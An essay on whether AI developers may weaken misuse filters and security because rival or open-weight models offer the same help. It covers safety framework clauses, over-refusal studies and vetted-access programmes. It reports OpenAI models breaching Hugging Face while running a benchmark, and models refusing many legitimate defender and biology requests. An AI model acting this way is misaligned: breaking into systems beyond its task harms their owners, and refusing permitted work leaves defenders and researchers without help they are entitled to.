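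These commitments may soon apply. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic said it had met the threshold for automated AI research, based on its rate of progress and the models it expects. According to a document from the day before, its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, had probably not met it. The commitments refer to a highly capable model that exists or is imminent, so which of them applies depends on how soon Anthropic expects to have one and how close it thinks its competitors are.

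### Protection against theft

Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework says that some protections lose much of their social value unless the whole industry adopts them. The February version went further and said that the company's adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. The company removed that sentence but still says it may adjust its security levels if a model is not meaningfully different from public models with weaker security.

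The argument for lowering safeguards is more convincing for security than for filters. Someone who can steal a model's weights from a large company can almost certainly download and run an open-weight model, so the difficulty of switching to one would prevent very little harm. If the open-weight model is as good as the company's, preventing the theft achieves little unless the thief would gain from using both. But a filter also stops people who couldn't set up another model.

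However, Google DeepMind's clause refers to publicly available models, which could include closed-weight ones. A thief would still have to steal the weights of a closed-weight model, even a badly protected one.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, treats security and safety measures separately. Williams and colleagues read its security commitment as permitting comparisons with open models. They found it less clear whether a developer may use a competitor's model to justify weaker safety measures, such as filters and refusal training. On their reading, the existence of an equally good open-weight model would better justify relaxing protection against theft than removing a filter.

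### The companies' reasons

Of the six companies, only OpenAI and Anthropic had given an explicit justification by October 2025. OpenAI said that a rival's unprotected model would limit how much its own safeguards could reduce risk. In the worked example, the alternative model does cancel 40% of the safeguards' effect, but the remaining 60% is not negligible. Williams and colleagues suggest that companies may also worry about spending time and money on safeguards when competitors might not, though this reason appears in none of the frameworks.

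Anthropic gave a fuller explanation for version 3, describing a collective action problem in which nobody can achieve the result alone. It argued that if one developer paused to improve safety while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

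When Anthropic (2026) announced the change, it also described what had gone wrong with the earlier policy. It had hoped that a model crossing a danger threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act. But the test results were ambiguous. Its models passed most quick biology tests, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but those results didn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models had come out by the time the trials finished. Meanwhile, governments were prioritizing competitiveness and growth.

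A single company might also be unable to achieve the highest levels of protection. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that security against the most capable state hackers was not currently possible and would probably need help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined its future requirements to be easy to meet, but said this would have defeated their purpose.

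These are reasons against promising to pause or to achieve state-proof security unilaterally, but they give much less support to removing an ordinary misuse filter. A company can keep competing while using a filter. Anthropic said it had introduced its existing protections unilaterally and at reasonable cost, which is consistent with its decision to keep them regardless of what competitors do.

Opinions differed on whether the change broke a promise. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post published on the day of the announcement, points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy and had warned that it might do so if competitors made no similar commitments. Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people had relied on the earlier promises when making important decisions. Both can be right, since a company can follow the terms of its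 policy and still disappoint people who thought it was binding.

### GovAI's objections

Williams and colleagues, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), argue that companies would struggle to show that lowering a safeguard is harmless. A company has to establish that the rival's model is dangerous, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that matching them would not meaningfully increase total risk. The frameworks do not explain how companies would establish any of these points.

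Measuring a rival model's capabilities is difficult, since companies are unsure even about their own models. Anthropic, for example, applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 in 2025 before it had determined whether the model needed them. Judging a rival's safeguards is even harder, because the company may keep some secret, and others, such as those it applies before release, may not be visible in the model's behaviour. Two companies can also get equally good protection from different techniques.

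A company that overestimates what a rival's model can do, or underestimates that model's safeguards, will be too quick to lower its own safeguards. Williams and colleagues add that competitive pressure encourages both mistakes, because the company making the judgement saves money if it decides that it can lower them.

The objection about secrecy applies mainly to closed-weight rivals. Outsiders tested the abilities and safeguards of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, within weeks of its release, and users can remove those safeguards anyway. With an open-weight rival, the effect on total risk is the hardest part to judge, because it depends on what people do after a safeguard blocks them.

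Williams and colleagues consider marginal risk a sensible way to assess a model in general, but they object to using competitors as the baseline without much more analysis and public discussion. Even perfectly accurate comparisons could weaken standards if companies lower their safeguards one after another, a problem the next section discusses.

### Has a company used one of these clauses?

Anthropic does not appear to have done so. In its February 2026 report, it rated each of its main catastrophic risks as low or very low and cited those ratings and the benefits of its work to justify continuing, so it did not need to argue that its share of a high risk was small. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* says that the August report also rated the risks as low, though with less confidence about automated AI research, and again concluded that the benefits justified continuing.

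OpenAI has promised to acknowledge any use of its clause, and it does not seem to have announced looser cyber safeguards because of GLM-5.3. It is harder to tell whether the other four companies have loosened safeguards for this reason, because the passages that Williams and colleagues quote from their frameworks contain no promise to announce such a decision. If Meta, Microsoft or Amazon concluded that a model added too little to count as dangerous, outsiders might see only an ordinary release.

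A company can also change its policy rather than use an exception. Anthropic's Board can approve a revision after consulting the Trust, but a decision based mainly on competitors needs approval from both the Board and the Trust. Mowshowitz expects companies to modify a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act cautiously when a model seems dangerous but hasn't crossed one. If that is right, a company's judgement at the time predicts its behaviour better than the exact wording of a clause does.

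Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy also has no threshold for hacking, where the marginal-risk argument has been most pressing. It has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI and automated research, and Mowshowitz finds the omission of hacking odd. If Anthropic loosened Claude's cyber safeguards because attackers already had GLM-5.3, the policy does not seem to require it to publish a comparison or ask the Board and the Trust for approval.

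## Is it a good reason to drop a safeguard that others offer the same help?

A developer may accept that its safeguards still prevent some harm but want to drop them because of their drawbacks. They block some legitimate work by network defenders, medical researchers and others. They take money and staff to run, and customers who tire of refusals may leave for a model with weaker safeguards. The developer might argue that if a determined attacker can download GLM-5.3, safeguards mostly get in the way of people who follow the rules.

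### What refusals cost defenders and scientists

In July 2026, OpenAI models that were running a benchmark broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. iTnews' *OpenAI models running benchmark breached AI platform Hugging Face* reports that the analysts investigating the attack switched to a Chinese model because safeguards on commercial models had blocked them. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) confirms that the company used GLM-5.2.

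Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, measured how often older models refused legitimate requests from defenders. They used 2,390 requests that students had made while defending live systems against professional attackers in a college competition. The models refused 12.2% of them overall, with rates of 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10.2% for GPT-4o and 6.6% for the open-weight Llama 3.3. Refusal rates were highest for some of the most important work, at 43.8% for making systems harder to attack and 34.3% for analysing malicious software.

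Saying that the work was authorised made the models more likely to refuse. They refused 21.8% of requests that included such a statement and 11.6% of those that didn't. When the researchers removed the statement from the first group, the rate fell to 13.7%. They suspect the models had learned to treat claims of permission as a trick, since attackers make such claims too.

These models date from 2024, and the researchers also counted vague answers as refusals, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models. But the problem remains. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that the safeguards on the company's generally available models "block most cyber work" and that the company is still trying to reduce mistaken blocks of secure coding.

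Biologists have similar complaints. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that lets it use tools. The models refused a significant share of routine tasks, yet missed many hazards that the testers had concealed. They reacted to the wording of a request more than to the biology, so they could refuse a harmless task because of a keyword and miss a dangerous protein structure. A safeguard like this slows researchers down and gives less protection than it should.

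However, *BioTIER* (2026) compared 52 models and found that a model can refuse more high-risk questions without refusing more ordinary biology questions. The number of mistaken refusals therefore depends largely on how well a developer has designed the safeguard, and a developer with a poorly designed filter can improve it instead of removing it.

### When is a safeguard worth keeping?

A safeguard is worth keeping when the harm it prevents exceeds its costs:

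S × H > C

S is the number of successful misuses the safeguard prevents in a year, H is the average harm per misuse, and C is the safeguard's yearly cost to legitimate users and the developer.

In one case from the worked example, the alternative is equally good and 90% of blocked people switch to it, so the safeguards prevent only 2.7 successes. If each success would do $5 million of harm, the safeguards prevent $13.5 million of harm. If refusals cost legitimate users $12 million and the safeguards cost $4 million to run, the total cost of $16 million exceeds the harm prevented, so the developer should drop them. Under the example's original assumptions, the safeguards prevent 16.2 successes, or $81 million of harm, and the developer should keep them.

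An alternative model reduces a safeguard's drawbacks as well as its benefits. Hugging Face's analysts still got help from an AI model, so the refusals only meant that they had to switch models and accept any difference in quality. If everyone could switch to an equal model without effort, safeguards would prevent no harm and barely inconvenience users. The remaining reasons to drop them would be the developer's own expenses and lost sales.

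Legitimate users may find it harder to switch models than misusers do, though. Campbell and colleagues point out that attackers can choose any tool, while defenders often have to follow their organisation's rules. Hugging Face was unusually well placed to switch because of its expertise in open-weight models. The case for dropping a safeguard is strongest when attackers can switch but defenders can't.

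### Access for vetted defenders

A developer can also keep a safeguard for the public and relax it for people whose identity and work it has checked. OpenAI introduced two such levels of access in August 2026 (Poireault, 2026, *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*). Daybreak Blue removes the outer filters for approved defensive work, such as analysing malware or responding to an attack. Daybreak Red adds models that OpenAI trained specifically for security, including offensive tasks.

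OpenAI tested the models on sensitive requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining exploits. The general version of GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them, and the same model with Blue access completed 2.0%. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is available only through Red, completed 95%. Blue makes little difference on these requests because the model still refuses many of them even without the filters. It should help more with ordinary defence. A security specialist quoted by Poireault said Blue closed the gap that had left Hugging Face's responders without leading models.

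Anthropic expanded its own programme to three levels in October. The programme is open to paying customers but not to free users, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). An earlier version of the rules required members to let Anthropic retain their data, which makes misuse easier to investigate. Lagonsin reports in *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence* (2026) that Anthropic reviews each application and still blocks prohibited uses for every member.

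Vetted access can reverse the result of the earlier calculation. Suppose a programme costs $1 million a year and removes three-quarters of the $12 million cost to legitimate users. The total cost falls from $16 million to $8 million. Even if 5% of the blocked misusers get in with false or stolen identities, the safeguards still prevent about $12.8 million of harm, so they are worth keeping. A developer should therefore compare dropping a safeguard with running the best version it could, which may differ from its current one.

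Project Glasswing suggests that restricted access can preserve much of a model's value for defence. About 50 partners found its first 10,000 serious flaws in roughly two months, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was then adding about 150 organisations. By October, the programme had verified at least 129,000 flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). That total may include minor flaws, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Neither shows what excluded defenders would have found. A volunteer on a free plan who maintains important software gets nothing from Anthropic's verification programme, and a company that applies during an attack has to wait for approval.

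### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

The keep-or-drop rule is based on consequences. Developers who cite their rivals often also claim that an act is morally acceptable if it makes little or no difference. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in a 1975 paper, available in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003).

Glover's main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did this research, but says, correctly, that someone else would take the job. Glover notes that a hired killer could say the same.

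Preventing a harm is worth no less when many similar harms remain, though people who claim that an act makes little difference often assume otherwise. Saving one life is just as valuable when millions of others can't be saved. In the same way, preventing 2.7 serious intrusions is worth as much when there are 40,000 others as when there are 40.

Harm can also seem to vanish when it is spread thinly. Glover imagines 100 armed bandits who each steal the lunch of one of 100 villagers. Later, feeling guilty, each bandit instead takes one bean from every villager's bowl of 100 beans. The villagers go just as hungry, but no bandit has taken a noticeable amount from anyone. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm, and calls this the principle of divisibility. The principle also applies to the earlier example of five companies whose models each raise novices'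 success rate by 4 points.

The claim that an act makes no difference at all is harder to answer. Many people would reply by asking what would happen if everyone did the same. Glover thinks this reply fails, because a full description of the scientist's act includes the fact that an equally qualified person would otherwise take the job. If everyone in that position accepted the job, the result would be the same as if only this scientist did.

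Glover looks for side effects instead. A scientist who declines can do something useful, and a refusal on principle may change how colleagues see the field. Some effects also reinforce themselves, and Glover calls these spirals. For example, when people stop buying a currency, confidence in it falls, so more people stop buying it.

Side effects won't always be large enough to settle the question. Glover also considers refusing simply to avoid doing wrong oneself, but objects that other people may suffer as a result. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a summary for students, says that on Glover's view, an act that truly makes no difference isn't wrong. A developer could use that conclusion only by showing that removing the safeguard changes nothing, including what other developers do later.

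### Two developers who are both right

Suppose two developers have equally good models, and everyone blocked by one will try the other. As in the worked example, 1,000 people attempt misuse, and each developer's safeguards would block the same 900 of them. Each person has a 4% chance of success with either model and a 1% chance with ordinary tools. The table shows how many succeed.

| | B has safeguards | B has none |
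|---|---|---|
| A has safeguards | 13 | 40 |
| A has none | 40 | 40 |

If B has no safeguards, A's prevent nothing, and the same is true the other way round. Each developer can correctly say that adding safeguards alone would achieve nothing. Yet if both had them, they would prevent 27 successes. (If one in ten of the people blocked by the first developer got past the second, they would prevent 24.3.)

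Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, explains why such cases trouble consequentialists, who judge acts by their results. If no single act changes the result, consequentialists seem to have no grounds to condemn any of the acts, even when the acts together do great harm.

The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed a starker version, in which two people shoot a third at the same moment and either shot alone would have been fatal. Neither shooter made the victim worse off, given what the other did. In *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, Parfit (1984) argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. In a rough draft, *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) withdrew this argument. He thought that the two killers together acted wrongly, but that each person could be judged morally by the expected effects of their own act.

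That change still leaves a reason to act. Parfit compares people in this position to walkers in a flat valley who can reach higher ground only by moving together. If moving requires no sacrifice, each should move as long as there is any chance the others will, since moving can't make things worse and may make them better.

Safeguards do cost something. Suppose that each developer's safeguards cost as much as three successful misuses would, and that x is the chance that the other developer will have safeguards too. A developer that cares about the total harm should have them if:

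27x > 3

It should therefore keep its safeguards if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that the other will have them. If it counts only its own costs, it will drop them whatever the other does, unless regulation, liability or an enforceable agreement changes its decision.

When both developers have safeguards, each can also make the opposite mistake of claiming too little credit. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026) follows Parfit in arguing that when two people's acts are both needed to save two lives, each person should count both lives. Each developer's safeguards are then worth all 27 successes rather than half, because removing either set would lose them all.

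The case applies to two companies that control their models, but not to a company facing GLM-5.3. Z.ai can't put safeguards back on copies that people have already downloaded, so x is zero for that model. Cooperation can still affect both companies' next models.

### Is it wrong to ask about marginal risk at all?

Some critics think nobody should justify a risk to other people's lives by pointing out that others pose the same risk. They compare AI developers to a laboratory doing gain-of-function research, which makes a pathogen more dangerous in order to study it. If the laboratory's security were so poor that it had a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, learning that another laboratory was just as careless would not make that risk acceptable.

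The comparison is convincing for accidents and loss of control, where a second careless organisation adds almost as much risk as the first. It works less well for misuse, because people blocked by one developer may go to another, whereas a virus contained in one laboratory doesn't escape from another instead. Williams and colleagues note that biosecurity experts sometimes reason marginally too. If many laboratories already work with a virus, they may consider the risk from one more relatively low. But those laboratories operate under strict regulation, and experts judge work with a new pathogen more strictly.

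The critics also argue that with between three and ten leading developers, each must account for at least a tenth of the total risk. If the total is a serious chance of human extinction, a tenth is still far too much. A reply shows that a developer's marginal contribution can be much smaller than an equal share. Suppose each developer has an 80% chance of building a system powerful enough to kill everyone, and the first such system determines the outcome and has a 90% chance of being unsafe.

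| Developers | Chance that someone builds it | Chance of catastrophe | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.3% | 2.9 points |

The arithmetic is correct, but it is a poor excuse for the third developer. Any of the three could call itself the third and say that it adds only 2.9 points. Together they would then take responsibility for less than 9 of the 89 points, and nobody would take responsibility for the rest. By the same arithmetic, one developer stopping alone would achieve little, which is a reason to seek an agreement covering all three.

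Defenders of AI companies also reply that developers build AI because they expect their involvement to improve the chances of a good outcome, not because their marginal risk is small. Even if that justifies competing, it doesn't by itself justify removing a filter.

### Causation and liability

Courts often ask whether a harm would have happened without the defendant's act. This test fails when two people start separate fires that reach a barn together, each large enough to destroy it, because each person can say that the other's fire would have destroyed the barn anyway. Parfit quotes the legal scholars Hart and Honoré, who wrote that in such cases the test "must break down altogether" unless courts also consider whether an act was sufficient for the harm.

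In the asbestos example used by Williams and colleagues, it took exposure at two of the five mines to cause the cancer, so no single mine was necessary or sufficient. The companies are therefore liable only under a test of whether each exposure was part of a combination that was sufficient. Some legal systems abandon the but-for test when several parties contribute to a harm.

Williams and colleagues suggest that similar reasoning could apply when several models produce sexual images of the same person without consent. They also see a particular danger for a company that recognises a risk, introduces a safeguard and later weakens it because of a competitor. The company would struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable, since it had already tried to prevent it. They don't offer a full legal analysis.

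Hacking is a less natural fit than the fires or the mines, because an attacker may use only one of the models and the harm also depends on the attacker's own choice. But even the possibility of being held liable gives a company a reason to keep a safeguard it would otherwise drop to save money.

### Why keep a safeguard that does little now?

A filter may prevent little harm on a model that GLM-5.3 has matched, but the developer may soon have a more capable model on which the same filter could prevent much more. Running the filter now shows the developer how people try to get past it and which legitimate users it blocks by mistake.

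Rebuilding a safeguard also takes money and time. Suppose a safeguard costs $2 million a year more than the harm it prevents would. If the developer has an even chance of needing it again within the year, and rebuilding it would cost $6 million, dropping it saves a net $2 million but adds an expected cost of $3 million. This argument for keeping a safeguard is weaker when the developer can switch it off and on again cheaply.

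Dropping a safeguard can also start one of Glover's spirals. Williams and colleagues describe a fast version and a slow one. In the fast version, a race to the bottom, one company drops its safeguards and others follow to stay competitive, so the least responsible company sets the standard for all. In the slow version, companies weaken their safeguards one at a time, and nobody notices how much the total risk has grown.

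Extending the two-developer example shows the slow version. Suppose 60% of the 900 blocked people already use an equally good model without safeguards, so 29.2 people succeed. Four more companies then drop their safeguards one at a time, and each time another 10% of the 900 find an unguarded model.

| Companies that have dropped safeguards | Successes | Increase from the last step |
|---|---|---|
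| None of the four | 29.2 | |
| One | 31.9 | 9.2% |
| Two | 34.6 | 8.5% |
| Three | 37.3 | 7.8% |
| Four | 40.0 | 7.2% |

If every company regards an increase of less than 10% as too small to matter, all four companies can drop their safeguards, and successes rise by 37% in total. Each company's percentage increase is smaller than the last, because it is measured against a baseline that the previous company raised. A limit on the total increase over a year would prevent this, but somebody would have to monitor the whole industry.

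Keeping a safeguard can also influence rivals, though this is hard to show. OpenAI and Anthropic expanded similar programmes for vetted defenders within two months of each other, but both were under pressure to stop blocking legitimate security work, so neither necessarily followed the other. Keeping a safeguard may also benefit the company directly. Williams and colleagues suggest that a reputation for safety can attract customers and staff, give a company more say in future regulation, and protect it somewhat if something goes wrong.
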